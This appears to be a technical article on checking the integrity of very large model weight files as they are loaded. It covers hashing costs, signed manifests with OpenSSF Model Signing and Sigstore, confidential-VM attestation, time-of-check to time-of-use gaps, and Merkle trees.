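# Checking the integrity of very large model weight files as they are loaded

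## How weights get from disk to GPU, and what a check has to establish

A large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, learned in training. The program that serves the model reads them from disk whenever it starts. Changing the weights changes the model, so an integrity check has to establish that the weights a machine is about to use are, bit for bit, the ones that a particular publisher released or a particular customer approved. Software distributors have long published checksums next to their downloads, but large models are harder to check. Their files run to hundreds of gigabytes, and the machine usually reads them well after it has booted. The weights are also easiest to check on disk, but they are copied a few times before they reach the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), where they are used.

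### What lies on the disk

Weights of this size are split across many files. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, has a *Kimi K2.7 Code* page that lists a copy of a trillion-parameter model with 64 weight files, most of them 9.81 GB, in a 595 GB repository. The files hold tensors, which are named arrays of numbers such as one layer's weight matrix. Their total size depends on the number format as well as the parameter count. In *Kimi K2 Thinking*, Willison (2025) gave the size of an earlier sibling of Kimi K2.7 Code as 594 GB and that of the original Kimi K2 as 1.03 TB. He thought the newer of the two was smaller because it uses 4-bit integers. Hugging Face also lists a copy of the larger Kimi K3 at 1.56 TB, with 96 weight files. In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked on faster loading for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which takes up 805 GB and has tens of thousands of tensors.

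The serving program never writes to the weight files. A new version of the model comes as a new set of files, and the old set stays unchanged, so a checker can compute a digest once and rely on it for as long as anyone uses that version. The repository also holds small configuration, tokenizer and Python files. A check of the weight files alone doesn't cover these, although a change to the tokenizer or code could also alter the model's answers.

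### The path of one byte

Before loading, the weights are stored on a solid-state drive, where a worn flash cell can corrupt them and anyone with write access can replace them. They may also have been wrong already when they arrived over the network.

The loader, the software that reads weight files and places the tensors in GPU memory, now requests the byte. It commonly does this through memory mapping, in which the operating system makes the file appear as a range of memory addresses and fetches data only when the program touches an address whose contents are still missing (a page fault). *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of start-up times in the inference server vLLM, describes this as vLLM's default method for safetensors, a common file format for weights. The drive delivers the byte to host memory, the memory attached to the CPU, where it stays in the page cache, which holds file data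 the operating system has already read. Some loaders don't use memory mapping. *ServerlessLLM* (2024) reports 112,000 page faults when a memory-mapping loader started a 7-billion-parameter model. Its own loader bypasses the page cache and reads into a buffer that belongs to the program, and this change alone raised throughput 2.1-fold. With either method, the drive's controller could deliver data that differs from what is on the disk. Once the byte is in host memory, a memory error can flip one of its bits, and on an ordinary machine any software with kernel privileges can overwrite it.

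The byte then travels from host memory to the GPU over the PCIe bus, the link between the CPU and the GPU. *UMLoad* (2026) describes loaders that copy to the GPU directly from the mapped file and others that first copy into a staging buffer in host memory. Software can also change the byte in the staging buffer, and a device on the bus could change it in transit. Once the byte is in GPU memory, the GPU's driver can overwrite it. The loader may also convert or rearrange the numbers, so even a load without tampering can leave bytes on the GPU that differ from those in the file.

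A confidential virtual machine protects part of this path. The CPU shields the virtual machine's memory from the host that runs it, so the host cannot reach the page cache or the loader's buffers. The path is still exposed where data arrives from the drive and where it leaves for the GPU. Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026), in *CVM-Store*, a storage system for such machines, explain that a drive cannot write into protected memory. Every byte first lands in a bounce buffer, an unencrypted area that the virtual machine shares with the host, and the host can change it there before the virtual machine copies it into private memory. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, treat the connection to the GPU as untrusted by default. In their design, the host must assign the GPU directly to the virtual machine, which must then obtain signed evidence that the GPU is in the expected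 configuration.

### Digests and reference values

A cryptographic hash function makes it possible to check whether any byte of the weight files has changed without comparing them with a good copy of several hundred gigabytes. It takes an input of any length and returns a short output of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, the most familiar such function, returns 32 bytes, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. For one 4.86 GB weight file, Hugging Face shows a digest that begins 02f1e631. Flipping any single bit in that file would change roughly half the bits of the digest.

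The function is cryptographic because it is infeasible to produce two different files with the same digest. If one file is already given, the best general method of finding a match for its SHA-256 digest is blind trial, which takes around 2^256 attempts. If an attacker can choose both files, finding a matching pair takes around 2^128 attempts, which is still infeasible. This second guarantee matters when the publisher is the suspect, because a dishonest publisher could otherwise prepare a harmless and a harmful set of weights with the same digest. An ordinary checksum such as CRC-32 catches most accidental changes but offers neither guarantee, and an attacker can defeat it in moments.

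A digest is useful only when compared with a reference value, the digest that the checker expects and has obtained beforehand from a source it trusts. Write w for the published weights, w′ for the bytes at hand, H for the hash function and r = H(w) for the reference value. The check tests whether H(w′) = r. If they are equal, w′ is w for all practical purposes. A passing check can still give false assurance if r came from the wrong source or if w′ was a different copy from the one that reached the GPU. A match also shows only that the weights are the published ones, so if the publisher trained a backdoor into the model, the backdoored weights will pass.

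### Reporting a digest or refusing to load

A machine can use a digest it has computed in two ways. For the boot process, *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) distinguishes measured boot, which records the digest of each component for someone else to inspect, from secure boot, which halts the machine when a verification fails.

The same choice arises for weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that measures and reports. It hashes the weights once at start-up and includes the digest in signed statements, and a remote verifier compares that digest with the expected one. The machine itself would run a wrong model until someone checked the digest. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves open models from confidential virtual machines, verifies and refuses. It uses dm-verity, a part of the Linux kernel that checks every disk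 read against a reference value. When a block does not match, the inference server gets an I/O error instead of the data.

Reporting and refusing both require hashing the same bytes. Reporting needs no reference value on the machine, which suits a service whose customers accept different models, but it protects only the customers who check. Refusing also protects customers who never check, but the reference value has to be on the machine before loading starts. A remote customer also needs some reason to believe that the machine is running the refusing code, which attestation can provide.

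### What a launch measurement covers

When a confidential virtual machine starts, the hardware takes a digest of its initial contents, the launch measurement. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, go through the procedure for AMD's version of the technology. A small separate processor on the CPU die takes in the initial memory one page at a time and extends a running digest D with each page:

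D_new = SHA-384(D_old, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

Because each step includes the previous result, the final value depends on every byte, the location of each page and the order of loading. The running machine can later request an attestation report of about 1 KB, which contains the launch measurement and 64 bytes that the machine supplies. The same small processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets in the chip. A remote verifier checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the measurement with a reference value.

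In a typical launch, the measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial ramdisk (a small starter file system), the kernel command line and the initial state of the CPU. Asad and colleagues state that it leaves out anything the machine loads after boot, such as a file system on a disk. Model weights are loaded after boot, so two machines with identical launch measurements can run different models and both produce genuine attestation reports. The GPU's own report does not cover the weights either. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, describes that report as a set of digests of components such as firmware and configuration, which a verifier compares with allowed values.

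Measuring a small value that represents the weights is more practical than including the weights themselves in the initial memory. Including 554 GB of weights would mean measuring about 135 million 4 KB pages, each with its own step in the chain above, on a processor that AMD did not design for bulk work. Tinfoil instead puts a 32-byte digest that commits to the whole model on the kernel command line. The launch measurement then covers both the digest and the kernel code that enforces it, before the machine reads any weights. A system that only reports the digest of its weights, without enforcing it, can put it in the 64 free bytes of the attestation report.

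### The check-to-use gap

A start-up script might compute the SHA-256 digest of every weight file, stop if any digest is wrong, and otherwise start the inference server, which opens the files and loads them. If somebody replaces the first file while the script is still hashing the last, the server loads the replacement even though the log shows that every file passed.

The check-to-use gap is the time between checking data and using it, which security engineers call time-of-check to time-of-use. This gap is long for large models. At 2 GB/s, one CPU core hashes a 9.81 GB file in about five seconds and a full 554 GB set of files in 277 seconds. By the time the server starts, the first file could have been changed without detection at any point in the previous four and a half minutes or so.

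The server may have to read some of the weights from disk again after the first pass. Sometimes the page cache still holds all the data, but the operating system can evict file pages from it, as *The Ingestion Tax* (2026) notes in its work on weights that stay in the cache. A machine with 512 GB of host memory cannot hold 554 GB of weights at all. The system rereads whatever it has dropped, and the second read returns what the disk holds by then, even if it has changed since the first pass.

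To close the gap, the checker must hash the same copy that the loader uses, and that copy must be in memory that the adversary cannot write to. Chantasantitam and colleagues apply this to training data. Their system measures a dataset once if it stays in protected memory, and measures each record when it is accessed if the dataset stays on disk. A confidential virtual machine must also copy data out of the bounce buffer before hashing it, because otherwise the host can change the data between the hash and the copy.

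### Three adversaries

How much of this matters depends on who, if anyone, is trying to interfere.

An interrupted download, a bad disk block or a flipped bit in memory can corrupt weights by accident. Any digest catches this, even one stored in the same folder as the weights, because an accident that changes the weights won't also change the digest to match.

An attacker who tampers with a download changes the files before they reach the machine, perhaps through the publisher's account or a mirror site. The attacker can also replace a digest stored in the same folder, so the reference value has to come from a separate source or be signed. A signature lets a user detect tampering after publication, though Google (2025), introducing a signing scheme for models, says that it prevents tampering as well as identifying the producer. Because this attacker has no access to the machine itself, they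 can't change the files between the check and their use, and one careful check after the download is enough.

A malicious host operator is hard to guard against. Sommer and colleagues assume an operator who can inspect, modify or replay anything outside the protected memory, including the disk, the bounce buffers and the traffic between them. Tinfoil gives the example of a provider who silently replaces the published weights with a quantized version, which uses fewer bits per number. An operator can show good files to the checker and other files to the loader. The operator can also bring back an old version of the model whose signature is still valid, which Sommer and colleagues point out may reintroduce a known backdoor. Preventing this requires a reference value for one exact version, because a signature that doesn't specify a version will still pass. On an ordinary machine no local check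 helps, since the operator can edit the checker. A check helps against this adversary only inside a confidential virtual machine whose launch measurement covers the checking code. Even then, the operator can refuse to run the machine. Asad and colleagues also say the technology doesn't promise protection against physical attacks on the hardware, and several such attacks have been demonstrated in practice.

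### The running example

The time comparisons assume one model and one machine. The model is 554 GB, the size Tinfoil gives for Kimi K2, the largest model in its benchmarks. That figure is probably in binary units, since the Kimi repository above is 595 billion bytes, or 554 binary gigabytes. The example treats it as 554 billion bytes, and the 7% difference changes none of the comparisons. The speeds are assumed round numbers, and each bare time is the size divided by the speed.

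| Step | Assumed speed | Bare time for 554 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Reading from storage | 10 GB/s | about 55 s |
| Hashing on one CPU core | 2 GB/s | 277 s |
| Copying to the GPU | 50 GB/s | about 11 s |

The three steps take 343 seconds if they run one after another. If the loader overlaps them perfectly, the load takes 277 seconds, which is the time one core needs for the hashing. Without hashing, a perfectly overlapped load would take 55 seconds, about a fifth as long.

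Some measured speeds are higher than these assumptions and some are lower. Sommer and colleagues measured 13.5 GiB/s from a single fast drive, but only 6.56 GB/s when a confidential virtual machine read through the ordinary kernel path. At the lower speed, the 55 seconds would become 84. SHA-256 ran at about 1 GB/s on 4 KB blocks on their AMD server processors, half the assumed rate, so the hash alone would take more than nine minutes. *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* (2026) gives a bus speed of about 64 GB/s for a full-width PCIe 5 link, and a server with several GPUs has several such links.

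Real loaders also take much longer than the bare times. Zhu and colleagues found that existing loaders took 45 to 67 seconds to load one GPU's 217 GB share of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which their hardware could move from host memory in about 1.2 seconds. The loaders were slow mostly because they handle tens of thousands of tensors one at a time. When loading is already this slow, the same hash adds a smaller fraction to the load time than the table suggests.

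## Hashing whole files before loading: digests, signed manifests and their cost

The simplest integrity check is a start-up script that hashes every weight file before the loader starts. It works with any loader and file format, and it needs no special kernel or GPU support. However, hashing several hundred gigabytes delays loading, and the length of the delay depends partly on the hash function's internal design.

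### Why extra cores do not speed up one digest

SHA-256 works through its input in blocks of 64 bytes. It keeps a 32-byte state, which starts at a fixed value h₀, and a function f mixes each block mᵢ into that state over 64 rounds:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ)

The state after the last block is the digest. Step i can't begin until step i − 1 has finished, because f takes the previous state as input. Hashing a 9.81 GB weight file takes about 153 million of these steps. A second core can't start on the second half of the file because it would need the state at the halfway point, which isn't available until the first core has hashed the first half.

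SHA-512 and BLAKE2b process their input as a chain of 128-byte blocks. BLAKE3 splits its input into 1 KB chunks, hashes them independently and combines the results in a tree, so several cores can work on one digest in parallel.

### How fast one core can hash

Many processors have instructions that carry out SHA-256 rounds in hardware, which makes hashing much faster. MinIO, a maker of storage software, lists the speeds it measured for its SHA-256 code in *sha256 simd*. With the instructions, the code hashes 1,979 MB/s on one core of a 3.7 GHz AMD Ryzen 7 2700X. Without the instructions, the code reached 449 MB/s on a 3.0 GHz Intel Xeon Platinum 8124M and at most 362 MB/s on a 3.1 GHz Intel Core i7. In a before-and-after test, MinIO reports a 3.84-fold gain from the instructions.

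The fastest figure in MinIO's list, 3,498 MB/s on the same Xeon, is the combined speed of hashing 16 separate inputs in parallel with wide vector instructions (AVX-512), each at about 219 MB/s. This would speed up hashing a folder of 64 weight files, but not a single large file.

Other published figures count clock cycles per byte. The benchmark project eBASH times messages of two lengths, such as 2,048 and 4,096 bytes, and divides the difference in cycles by the difference in length (*results hash*, 2026). Each of its result pages is named for the machine tested. In *amd64 cezanne*, labelled with the code name of an AMD laptop chip, SHA-256 takes 2.02 cycles per byte and SHA-512 takes 4.22. *amd64 titan0* lists BLAKE2b at 3.08 and BLAKE3 at 0.99. *amd64 alder2,big*, probably the large core of an Intel Alder Lake chip, lists BLAKE3 at 0.93 and SHA-256 at 2.05. A developer on the Linux kernel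 mailing list reports a little under 3 cycles per byte for BLAKE2b on a newer chip, an AMD Zen 5 (*Implementation of Ascon-Hash256*).

The table converts the cycle counts into speeds for a core running at an assumed 4 GHz.

| Hash function | Processor or machine | One core | Time for 554 GB | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256, hash instructions | AMD Ryzen 7 2700X | 1.98 GB/s | 280 s | MinIO |
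| SHA-256, no hash instructions | Intel Xeon Platinum 8124M | 0.45 GB/s | 1,234 s | MinIO |
| SHA-512 | cezanne | 0.95 GB/s | 584 s | eBASH |
| BLAKE2b | titan0 | 1.30 GB/s | 427 s | eBASH |
| BLAKE3 | alder2,big | 4.30 GB/s | 129 s | eBASH |

BLAKE3 may be even faster on real weight files, because a single core can use vector instructions to process many chunks at once, and a 4 KB test message has only four chunks. SHA-512 takes twice as long as SHA-256 on cezanne, but it is usually faster on 64-bit processors without hash instructions. The Xeon's 449 MB/s is about 6.7 cycles per byte at its stated clock speed, well above 4.22.

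Users often can't choose the hash function. Hugging Face shows SHA-256 digests for its weight files, so checking a file against them requires SHA-256. But a company that has checked a model once can compute its own BLAKE3 reference digests and use them for every later check.

### From digests to a signed manifest

A model with 64 weight files needs at least 64 reference values, all of which the user has to get from a trusted source. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) reduces this to one signature. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published the format in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it.

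The publisher's tool computes a digest for each file in the model's folder, including the configuration and tokenizer files. It then writes a manifest, which lists each file with its digest, and signs the whole manifest.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the layers of the resulting signature file. The innermost layer is the manifest, written as an in-toto statement, which is a standard format for claims about software. An envelope holds the statement and its signature. The outermost layer, a Sigstore bundle, adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or certificate chain. The signature file sits next to the model, and the publisher doesn't have to change the model files.

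The user's verification tool first checks the signature on the manifest. It then hashes the files on disk again, builds a fresh manifest and compares it with the signed one. In Red Hat's example, someone signs a 2-billion-parameter model and then deletes its config.json, and the next verification fails.

The comparison has to cover the complete manifest. Maruseac warns in the notes to an early version of the format (*Add in-toto format with hashes of shards as subjects*) that a tool can miss a deleted file, a renamed file or two files with swapped names if it only checks that each file's digest appears somewhere in the signed list. Every digest it looks up is genuine, but the model is no longer the one the publisher signed. Signing each file separately has a similar weakness because, as Red Hat points out, users could mix signed files that don't belong together.

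Publishers can sign a model with an ordinary private key, with a certificate or through Sigstore, an open-source signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign the model. Sigstore records the signing in a public log that nobody can edit without being detected. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, this helps a company notice when a rogue insider signs a model in its name, though someone at the company has to monitor the log.

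The verifier must also know whose signature to expect, because an attacker can sign a tampered model with their own account. Sigstore's *model_signing* has default settings for hashing and signing but none for verification, because no sensible default exists. To rule out older versions, whose signatures are still valid, the user can also require a specific manifest digest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests computing such a digest so that other documents can refer to the whole model by a single value.

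### Hashing parts of a file in parallel

When each file has its own digest, different cores can hash different files, but a model with only a few large files leaves most cores idle. The model-signing library, the reference implementation of OMS, therefore has an optional mode that cuts every file into equal parts. Each part gets its own SHA-256 digest and manifest entry, which records where the part starts and ends. Worker threads hash the parts in any order. This makes the manifest larger, according to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*. The library ignores the part setting for BLAKE3, which already runs in parallel within a file.

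In an early benchmark by Sigstore, a server with an AMD EPYC 7B12 processor and 48 virtual CPUs verified the 14 GB model falcon-7b in 11.8 seconds with the older method and in 1.8 seconds by hashing 1 GB parts in parallel. About 0.6 seconds of each figure is fixed overhead, since an 8 KB file took that long as well. Sigstore ran each test only once. A machine with two virtual CPUs and 4 GB of memory took about two minutes with either method, probably because disk speed was the limit.

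The library's default part size used to be about 1 MB. In *add shard benchmark experiment*, Schrock (2025) timed the hashing of models at sizes from 1 MiB to 10 GiB and recorded how large the manifest became. Some of the results:

| Part size | falcon-7b | gemma-7b | Llama-3.1-405B (2.2 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MiB | 9.97 s, 7.8 MB manifest | 23.58 s, 13.3 MB | 2,043 s, 703 MB |
| 50 MiB | 1.97 s, 160 KB | 3.62 s, 270 KB | 1,941 s, 14.2 MB |
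| 1 GiB | 1.90 s, 12 KB | 2.97 s, 17 KB | 1,940 s, 789 KB |
| 2 GiB | 1.64 s, 8 KB | 2.65 s, 10 KB | 1,940 s, 469 KB |
| 10 GiB | 7.29 s, 4 KB | 8.54 s, 6 KB | no result |

Hashing in small parts is slow because the library has to manage thousands of them. At 10 GiB the times rise again, presumably because a part is then as large as a whole file and a single core has to hash it. Schrock initially read the data as favouring 2 GiB.

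Two days later, in *change default shard size to 1GB*, Schrock (2025) settled on 1 GB. Hugging Face splits models into 5 GB files by default, so a size of 1 or 2 GB still gives several parts per file, and Schrock found round decimal numbers easier to read. According to the release note, speed improved by 5 to 87% and the manifest shrank by 99.9%. In the benchmark, going from 1 MiB to 1 GiB cut the time by 87% for gemma-7b but by only 5% for Llama-3.1-405B. The amount of data the library requests per read also affects speed. Schrock (2025) had changed that setting a month earlier, in *change default chunk size to 1 MB*, for a reported gain of 50 to 80%.

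Llama-3.1-405B gained so little because 2.2 TB doesn't fit in memory. Schrock notes that the disk becomes the bottleneck for models of this size. The test read about 1.13 GB/s regardless of part size, while falcon-7b, presumably already in the page cache, was processed at more than 8 GB/s. For very large models, then, part size mostly affects the size of the manifest. Scaled down from the Llama figures, the manifest for a 554 GB model would be about 0.2 MB with 1 GiB parts and 177 MB with 1 MiB parts.

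### Signed models in NGC, and the standard in 2026

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used OMS for every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company signs each version just before publication, and the catalogue marks it with a badge. To verify a model, a user downloads it with its signature, fetches NVIDIA's public certificate and runs the open-source verification tool. NVIDIA also recommends checking the digest of the tool's installation package, which is sensible because a tampered verifier could approve any model.

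The weak point in this procedure is that users download the certificate from the same NGC service as the model. An attacker who controlled that service could give a new user a matching model, signature and certificate. A user who had kept the certificate from an earlier download would notice that it had changed.

Adoption beyond NVIDIA is harder to judge. OpenSSF also names Google's model hub Kaggle as having integrated the format, and CoSAI recommends OMS over several older signing systems, some of which don't scale to large models. The software has developed slowly. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) came out in October 2025, and the project's documentation still gave that version number in June 2026. Although version 1.0 came out in April 2025, the package page still labels the library as alpha, an early stage of development. The library supports digests for files and parts of files,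 but not yet for individual tensors.

### The running example with more cores

Suppose the 554 GB model consists of 64 equal files of 8.66 GB. With whole-file digests, up to 64 cores can work at once. Each core hashes 2 GB/s if it has hash instructions and 0.45 GB/s if it doesn't, and the storage delivers 10 GB/s. The hashing pass runs at the combined speed of the cores or the speed of the storage, whichever is lower.

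| Cores | Files on storage | Files already in the page cache | Files on storage, no hash instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 277 s | 277 s | 1,231 s |
| 2 | 139 s | 139 s | 616 s |
| 4 | 69 s | 69 s | 308 s |
| 8 | 55 s | 35 s | 154 s |
| 32 | 55 s | 9 s | 55 s |

Five cores with hash instructions can hash data as fast as the storage delivers it, so adding more cores doesn't speed up hashing. Without those instructions, it takes 23 cores. BLAKE3 would need only three at the speed in the earlier table, which frees CPU time but doesn't shorten the wait.

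On slower storage, one core can be enough. At the 1.13 GB/s of Schrock's Llama test, reading 554 GB takes a little over eight minutes, and a single core with hash instructions could hash the data faster than it arrived. Splitting the 64 files into parts doesn't help in any of these cases, because there are already enough files to hash in parallel. Splitting helps when a model has a few large files on fast storage or in the page cache.

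### Reading everything twice

After the verifier finishes, the loader opens the same files and reads them again. An unchecked load of the example takes at least 55 seconds, limited by storage speed. With the check, hashing takes 55 seconds on five cores before loading begins.

The loading time after the check depends on how much of the model is still in the page cache. If the machine has 1 TB of host memory, the whole model stays cached after the verifier reads it, and the loader can copy it to the GPU in as little as 11 seconds. The total is then 66 seconds, only 11 more than without the check. If nothing remains in the cache, the loader needs the full 55 seconds again and the total doubles to about 111.

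On a machine with 512 GB of memory, the model exceeds memory by 42 GB. The second pass has to read at least that much from storage, which takes four seconds, and may have to read everything. If the operating system always drops the oldest data first and the loader reads the files in the same order as the verifier, each file is dropped from the cache shortly before the loader reaches it. Linux uses a more complicated rule, so the result in practice is hard to predict. Loaders that bypass the page cache, such as the one in *ServerlessLLM*, always read from storage again, however much memory the machine has.

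The second read also leaves a gap between check and use, though hashing on five cores instead of one shortens it from four and a half minutes to just under one. If the drive returns a corrupted block on the second read, nothing detects it. CoSAI's paper states that the signature guarantees only that nobody changed the files between signing and verification. It advises users to verify right after the download and, ideally, again just before loading the model from disk.

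A loader can narrow the gap further by checking one file, loading it and then moving on to the next. OMS allows this because the manifest has a separate digest for every file. One core needs about 4.3 seconds to hash an 8.66 GB file, and the page cache only has to hold that one file until the loader has read it. Some gap remains as long as the loader reads the file separately after the check. Closing it requires hashing the bytes during the transfer, in the same buffer the loader copies them from.

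### When a check before loading is enough

An attacker who only tampers with downloads and has no access to the user's machine can't exploit the gap. Verifying a signed manifest once on an uncompromised machine stops this attacker, provided the user knows whose signature to expect. CoSAI likewise argues that a malicious or compromised model hub can't alter a signed model without the user noticing.

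This argument is right for the situation it describes, and that situation covers most people who download an open model. The check also has an advantage over methods that verify data during loading, because the loader doesn't interpret any file until the whole model has passed. A malformed file from a tampered download therefore never reaches code that might have a bug.

The argument fails if the attacker has access to the machine or operates it. It is also weaker for files on shared network storage, because other machines can write to them even if the one running the model is uncompromised. A confidential virtual machine doesn't help by itself if the files stay on a disk that the host controls, because the host can still return different data for the two reads.

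### Reusing an earlier result

Servers restart often, and operators would like to avoid 55 seconds of hashing at every start. They could verify the model once, record that it passed and skip the hashing at later starts, but the gap between checking the file and loading it would then grow from a minute to weeks or months.

The note usually identifies a file by its path, size and time of last modification. None of these depends on every byte, so a worn flash cell can corrupt the data without changing them. An attacker with write access can replace the file with another of the same size and use an ordinary command to restore the old modification time. Someone with administrator rights can write to the disk underneath the file system, which then doesn't register a change. If the attacker can write to the folder that holds the note, they may not need to imitate the old file.

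A stored result can also go out of date while the files stay intact. If a publisher discovers that its signing key was stolen, it may withdraw the models signed with that key, but a server that relies on an old stored result will continue to load them. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, call for checking signatures each time the model is used. An operator who skips rehashing the files could at least recheck the signature at every start, which takes little time because the manifest is small.

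With Sigstore, users can either verify a model themselves or trust the model hub's verification. The hub hashed its own copy, perhaps long before the download, so its result doesn't cover later changes to the user's copy.

A stored check result is much safer to rely on if nobody can change the files afterwards. An operator can partly prevent changes by keeping the models on a volume that the server can only read and using a separate account to install new versions. This protects against a compromised server process, but disk errors and a malicious host can still change the data.

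## Merkle trees: checking part of a file against one root hash

To check one tensor against a whole-file digest, a loader has to hash the entire file, which takes one core 4.3 seconds for an 8.66 GB weight file. A manifest with a digest for each part of the file allows smaller checks, but the manifest grows as the parts shrink. With parts of 4,096 bytes, the 554 GB model has about 135 million parts, and their digests take up 4.3 GB. To check one part, a loader would first have to hash all 4.3 GB to confirm that the manifest is genuine.

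A Merkle tree avoids this by cutting the list into small pieces and hashing each piece, then doing the same with the resulting shorter list until a single digest is left. This 32-byte digest, called the root hash, is the only one the checker has to trust.

### A tree over eight blocks

Suppose a file is split into eight equal blocks, B1 to B8. The builder computes a digest for each block, so h1 = H(B1). It then hashes neighbouring digests in pairs, so h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), where ‖ joins two strings end to end. Two more rounds of pairing produce the root R.

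```
                         R
                /                 \
           h1234                   h5678
          /     \                 /     \
       h12       h34           h56       h78
      /   \     /   \         /   \     /   \
     h1   h2   h3   h4       h5   h6   h7   h8
     B1   B2   B3   B4       B5   B6   B7   B8
```

Suppose a loader has R from a trusted source and reads B3 from an untrusted disk. It also reads h4, h12 and h5678, the digests that sit beside the path from B3 to the root. It then computes:

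1. h3 = H(B3)
2. h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
3. h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34)
4. R′ = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)

If R′ = R, the loader accepts the block. The check takes four short hash computations and 96 bytes of extra data, and the loader never reads the other seven blocks. The three extra digests need no protection, because a wrong one would also produce a wrong R′. The tree can therefore be stored on the same untrusted disk as the weights.

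### Why a forged block fails

An attacker can pass the check with a forged block only by finding a collision, which is two different inputs with the same digest. Suppose the attacker supplies a block B3* that differs from B3, along with any neighbouring digests they like, and the computation still ends in R, as the genuine one does. If the inputs to the last hash differ between the two computations, they form a collision. If they are the same, both computations had the same h1234, and the same reasoning applies one level down. If there is no collision at any higher level, then H(B3*) = H(B3), which is a collision because the blocks differ.

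An attacker who starts from a published tree has to find a second preimage, which is different data that matches an already fixed digest. If the attacker doesn't mind which block of the 554 GB model is replaced, they can try to match about 136 million digests at once, which lowers the work from around 2^256 attempts to around 2^229. A dishonest publisher who prepares both versions needs only an ordinary collision, but finding one is also infeasible.

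The argument holds only if the checker can tell a data block from a pair of digests. If it can't, the attacker doesn't need a collision. They can present a file of four blocks, h1 ‖ h2, h3 ‖ h4, h5 ‖ h6 and h7 ‖ h8. The digests of these blocks are h12, h34, h56 and h78, so the root is again R. The forged file would be useless as weights, but the checker would have accepted bytes that the publisher never released. Checking the length doesn't always prevent this, because a node that holds 128 digests of 32 bytes is as long as a 4,096-byte data block.

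Designers can prevent this by hashing blocks and inner nodes differently, for example by adding a 0 byte to the front of every block and a 1 byte to the front of every inner node before hashing. They can also fix the tree's shape in advance. For a file of eight blocks, the checker will then accept only paths with exactly three neighbouring digests.

Knowing the file's exact length also matters when the blocks don't fill the tree. In *Sentry*, a system for authenticating models on the GPU, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) add a padding node to any level of the tree with an odd number of nodes. If that node were a copy of its neighbour, a seven-block file would have the same root as an eight-block file that repeats the last block.

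### Depth and storage

Let S be the size of the data, b the block size, d the digest size and k the number of children per node. Then:

- number of blocks: N = S / b, rounded up
- levels of nodes: L = log_k N, rounded up
- storage for the tree: T ≈ S × (d / b) × k / (k − 1)

The storage formula adds up N digests for the blocks, about N/k for the level above, N/k² for the next, and so on. For the 554 GB model with 4,096-byte blocks and 32-byte digests, N is about 135 million. If each node is also a 4,096-byte block (a "hash block" in this table), it can hold 128 child digests.

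| Level | Hash blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (digests of the data) | 1,056,672 | 4.33 GB |
| 2 | 8,256 | 33.8 MB |
| 3 | 65 | 266 KB |
| 4 (top) | 1 | 4 KB |

The whole tree takes up 4.36 GB, or 0.79% of the data. Tinfoil, whose trees also have 128 children per node, measured about 0.8% overhead on models from 549 MB to 554 GB.

A binary tree over the same blocks has 28 levels, because 2^27 is just under 135 million, and takes up about 8.7 GB. But checking a block requires only 28 neighbouring digests, or 896 bytes, compared with about 16 KB for the wide tree, so a binary tree suits proofs sent over a network. The wide tree suits a drive that reads 4 KB at a time, since a check takes four reads instead of up to 28.

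### Choosing the block size

Larger data blocks make the tree smaller, but the checker has to read at least one whole block to check a single byte. In the table, only the data block size varies, and the hash blocks stay at 4,096 bytes. The last column is for the case where no part of the tree is in memory yet.

| Data block | Levels | Tree for 554 GB | Share of data | Minimum read to check one byte |
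|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 KiB | 5 | 17.4 GB | 3.1% | 21 KiB |
| 4 KiB | 4 | 4.36 GB | 0.79% | 20 KiB |
| 64 KiB | 4 | 273 MB | 0.05% | 80 KiB |
| 1 MiB | 3 | 17 MB | 0.003% | 1,036 KiB |

Using blocks smaller than 4 KiB has no benefit here, because most of the data read is then the path through the tree. In practice, a checker soon has to read less of the path for each block. With 4 KiB blocks, the upper three levels total 34 MB, so the checker can verify them once and keep them in protected memory. Each hash block on the lowest level covers 512 KiB of consecutive data, so a loader that reads from front to back needs a new one only every 128 data blocks.

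A loader that always reads whole tensors of many megabytes could use 1 MiB blocks and lose very little. Small blocks are worth the extra hash storage when software reads scattered pieces, or when the operating system does the checking and handles memory in 4 KB pages.

### Parallel hashing, partial checks and updates

As Gan and Ghodsi point out, a Merkle tree removes the step-by-step dependency of an ordinary hash. Any number of cores can then hash different blocks of the same file, even with SHA-256. The total work rises slightly because the tree adds 0.8% and SHA-256 needs one extra 64-byte step per block for padding, which adds 1.6% at this block size. One core would need about 284 seconds for the 554 GB model instead of 277.

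Partial checks save much more time. If eight machines each load an eighth of the model, each can check its own 69 GB against the same root in about 35 seconds on one core. The loader can also detect a bad block as soon as it reads it, and then fetch only that block again.

Even with a Merkle tree, if the loader reads a block from disk again after checking it, the block could have changed in between without being detected. But because the blocks are small, the loader can check each one in the same buffer it copies from, and dm-verity does something similar inside the kernel on every disk read.

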